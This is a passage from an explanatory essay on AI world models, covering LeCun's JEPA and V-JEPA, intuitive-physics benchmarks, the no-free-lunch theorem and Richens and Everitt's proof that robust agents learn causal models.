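A mismatch can also start with the person who poses the problem. In late 2025 Aristotle proved a statement listed as number 124 on a website that collects open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to the mathematician Terence Tao, Erdős had left out a key condition in two of the three papers where he stated the problem, and without it the result follows from a known theorem. Nobody had noticed that this version was easy. Aristotle's proof was correct, but the harder version remained open.

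For everyday questions, most of the work is translating the question into formal terms. A checker could prove that you should drive to the car wash if somebody had stated that the car must be there. If a system left out this premise and looked for the option that uses the least fuel, it could produce a valid proof that you should walk. Chaudhri and colleagues describe systems that turn documents into formal rules and check claims against those rules, but say that human reviewers must still confirm that the rules represent what the documents mean.

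### Predicting states of the world instead of words

Yann LeCun doubts that training on language alone can lead to human-like intelligence. He wants machines to learn a world model, which is an internal account of how their surroundings change, including what their own actions will do. Others think language models acquire one as a by-product of learning to predict text. In a 2023 interview quoted by The Yale Review, Ilya Sutskever said that a network trained to predict text accurately is "learning a world model". The taxi and orbit experiments by Vafa and colleagues show that good predictions don't guarantee a correct world model.

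LeCun proposed his alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). A video contains many details that nobody could predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will move, and a network trained to predict every pixel uses much of its capacity on them. JEPA predicts a summary of the scene instead, so it can ignore the leaves and keep track of a car passing in front of them.

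V-JEPA, the version for video, has three parts. An encoder turns the visible parts of a video into lists of numbers. A second encoder does the same for the whole video, including the parts hidden from the first. A predictor then tries to work out the second encoder's numbers for the hidden parts from the first encoder's output:

error = |predicted numbers for the hidden part − actual numbers for the hidden part|

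If both encoders gave the same numbers for every video, the error would be zero, but the network would have learned nothing. To prevent this, training adjusts only the first encoder and the predictor. The second encoder is a slowly updated average of earlier versions of the first.

V-JEPA is still a neural network trained on data. It could learn shortcuts like any other, and its summaries could leave out a detail that turns out to matter. The proposal changes what the network predicts, but its reliability still depends on what the training covered.

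### Tests of physical surprise

Psychologists test what babies know about objects by showing them impossible events, such as a toy vanishing behind a screen, and measuring whether they look longer. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025), Garrido and colleagues adapted the method to V-JEPA. They showed it pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible, and recorded its prediction error on each. It passed if the error was larger for the impossible one.

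Without training on the task, V-JEPA chose correctly in 98% of pairs from a collection called IntPhys, where guessing would give 50%. Networks that predict pixels, and language models that accept video, scored close to 50%. This is good evidence that predicting summaries can teach a network regularities such as the persistence of hidden objects. On two other collections, however, V-JEPA scored only 60% to 70%.

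A harder test, IntPhys 2 (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), followed within months and used more varied and realistic simulated scenes. People were nearly perfect, while most models performed at about chance. V-JEPA 2, a larger successor trained on more than a million hours of video, was also close to chance. The near-perfect score on the original test had not shown that the network would recognise impossible events in more complex scenes, and errors in other networks were surprising for the same reason.

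V-JEPA 2 has also controlled robot arms. Assran and colleagues (2025) trained it further on at most 62 hours of robot video, then used it in two laboratories that did not appear in that video. The system predicted the results of possible movements and chose the one expected to bring the scene closest to a picture of the goal. It picked up and moved a cup in 80% of attempts and a box in 65%. This is a success in new settings, though the trials were few and the tasks simple. The system also needed help that a person picking up a cup wouldn't. Assran and colleagues reported that it was sensitive to the position of the camera, and that they had tried several positions by hand before choosing one that worked well.

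*LeWorldModel* (Maes and colleagues, 2026) describes a JEPA with about 15 million parameters that can learn directly from pixels on a single graphics processor. Its prediction error reliably rose when events were physically implausible, but the tests used the kinds of simulated environment it had trained on.

LeCun ultimately hopes for machines that plan over long periods, reason at several levels of detail and learn common sense from observation. His 2022 paper proposes a design for such a machine but contains no experiments showing that it works. The published tests support the narrower claim that predicting summaries works better than predicting pixels for some kinds of physical knowledge. None of them measured whether the models fail on the same cases as people.

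### What the no-free-lunch theorem implies

Some limits apply to every technology that has to deal with cases it hasn't seen. The best known is the no-free-lunch theorem for learning, which David Wolpert published in 1996. Suppose you know which of some kinds of mushroom are poisonous, and you must classify 20 kinds you haven't seen. Those 20 could divide into poisonous and edible in 2²⁰, or about a million, ways. If all of these are equally likely, any method of guessing will get ten right on average, even one that does the opposite of what the evidence suggests.

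The theorem implies that no method can generalise without assumptions about the world. This is true of Cyc, V-JEPA and people. For example, a learner that sorted the stars and moons by shape must already have had a preference for shape.

But the theorem's average gives equal weight to every possible world, and almost all of those worlds have no pattern to find. In our world, similar mushrooms often have similar chemistry and objects continue to exist behind screens. A method whose assumptions fit such regularities can do much better than one whose assumptions don't. The theorem sets no limit on how closely a machine's assumptions could fit our world, so it doesn't imply that machines must keep making surprising errors or that data-driven systems must fail.

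### What a robust agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent with low regret under a sufficiently wide range of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. An agent here is anything that chooses actions to achieve a goal, and its regret is how much worse it does on average than if it had made the best possible choice. A causal model specifies which things affect which others, and how strongly, so it can predict what happens when somebody interferes.

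Suppose an agent looks at the lawn and decides whether to take an umbrella. It scores one point for taking the umbrella on a rainy day or leaving it on a dry one, and zero otherwise. It rains on 30% of days, and when the lawn is wet there is a 90% chance that it is raining. An agent that treats wet lawns as a cause of rain will make the same choices as one that understands that rain wets lawns. Both take the umbrella when the lawn is wet, so a record of ordinary days would not show which agent is which.

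Now a neighbour hoses the lawn, and the agent knows it. The chance of rain is back to 30%, so the best choice is to leave the umbrella at home. The agent with the wrong causal model still takes it and is wrong on 70% of such days. Nobody could have predicted this from its error rate on ordinary days.

Richens and Everitt show that an observer could recover the causal model from a robust agent's choices. Suppose that with probability *q* somebody only hoses the lawn, and that otherwise somebody hoses it and also makes it rain. The lawn is wet in both cases, and the agent knows *q* but not which of the two has happened. The chance of rain is then:

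0.3q + (1 − q) = 1 − 0.7q

The agent should leave the umbrella when this is below one half, which happens when *q* is above 5/7 (about 0.71). An observer who sees the agent change its choice at 5/7 can work backwards to the 30% chance of rain after hosing. If the observer repeats this with the lawn covered to keep it dry and finds the same switching point, the state of the lawn has no effect on the rain. The observer can make other changes to learn how rain affects the lawn.

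The theorem also covers imperfect agents. When regret is small, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to it, and some weak causal links may be impossible to detect. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find low-regret choices after such changes.

The assumptions are demanding:

- The agent must do well under interventions on every relevant part of the environment, including mixtures of interventions such as the one with the hose. An agent that copes with fewer changes may need only part of the causal model.
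- The best choice must depend on how the environment behaves. If taking an umbrella were always best, the agent would need to know nothing about rain.
- The agent's choice must not affect the parts of the environment that determine its score. Taking an umbrella doesn't change the weather, but a driver's steering changes the position of the car. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases.
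- The theorem holds for "almost all" environments, which excludes some very finely balanced ones where a cause has no effect on the average score.

The agent is also told what has changed. This makes the theorem stronger, because coping with an unannounced change is at least as hard.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a related theorem about agents that pursue goals over several steps. The exception is an agent whose goal is only the immediate result, which can be optimal without learning how its actions change the world. Whether a system needs a world model therefore depends on its task.

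In Richens and Everitt's theorem, an agent has "learned" a causal model if its choices contain the same information as the model, even if it stores nothing that looks like a diagram of causes. The theorem applies to any architecture and any training method, so it gives no reason to prefer rules to networks. Either kind of system can meet the theorem's requirement, but only if it has the causes right.

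More examples of the same kind can't always show a learner what causes what. If it watched a lawn through a window for a million more ordinary days, it could measure the link between wet grass and rain more precisely, but it still couldn't tell which causes the other. To find out, it would need some days when somebody used a hose, or prior knowledge about lawns. Richens and Everitt make the same point about a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received a treatment. To keep making good decisions without retraining, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce the symptoms. A medical AI that replaced the doctor would need the same causal knowledge.
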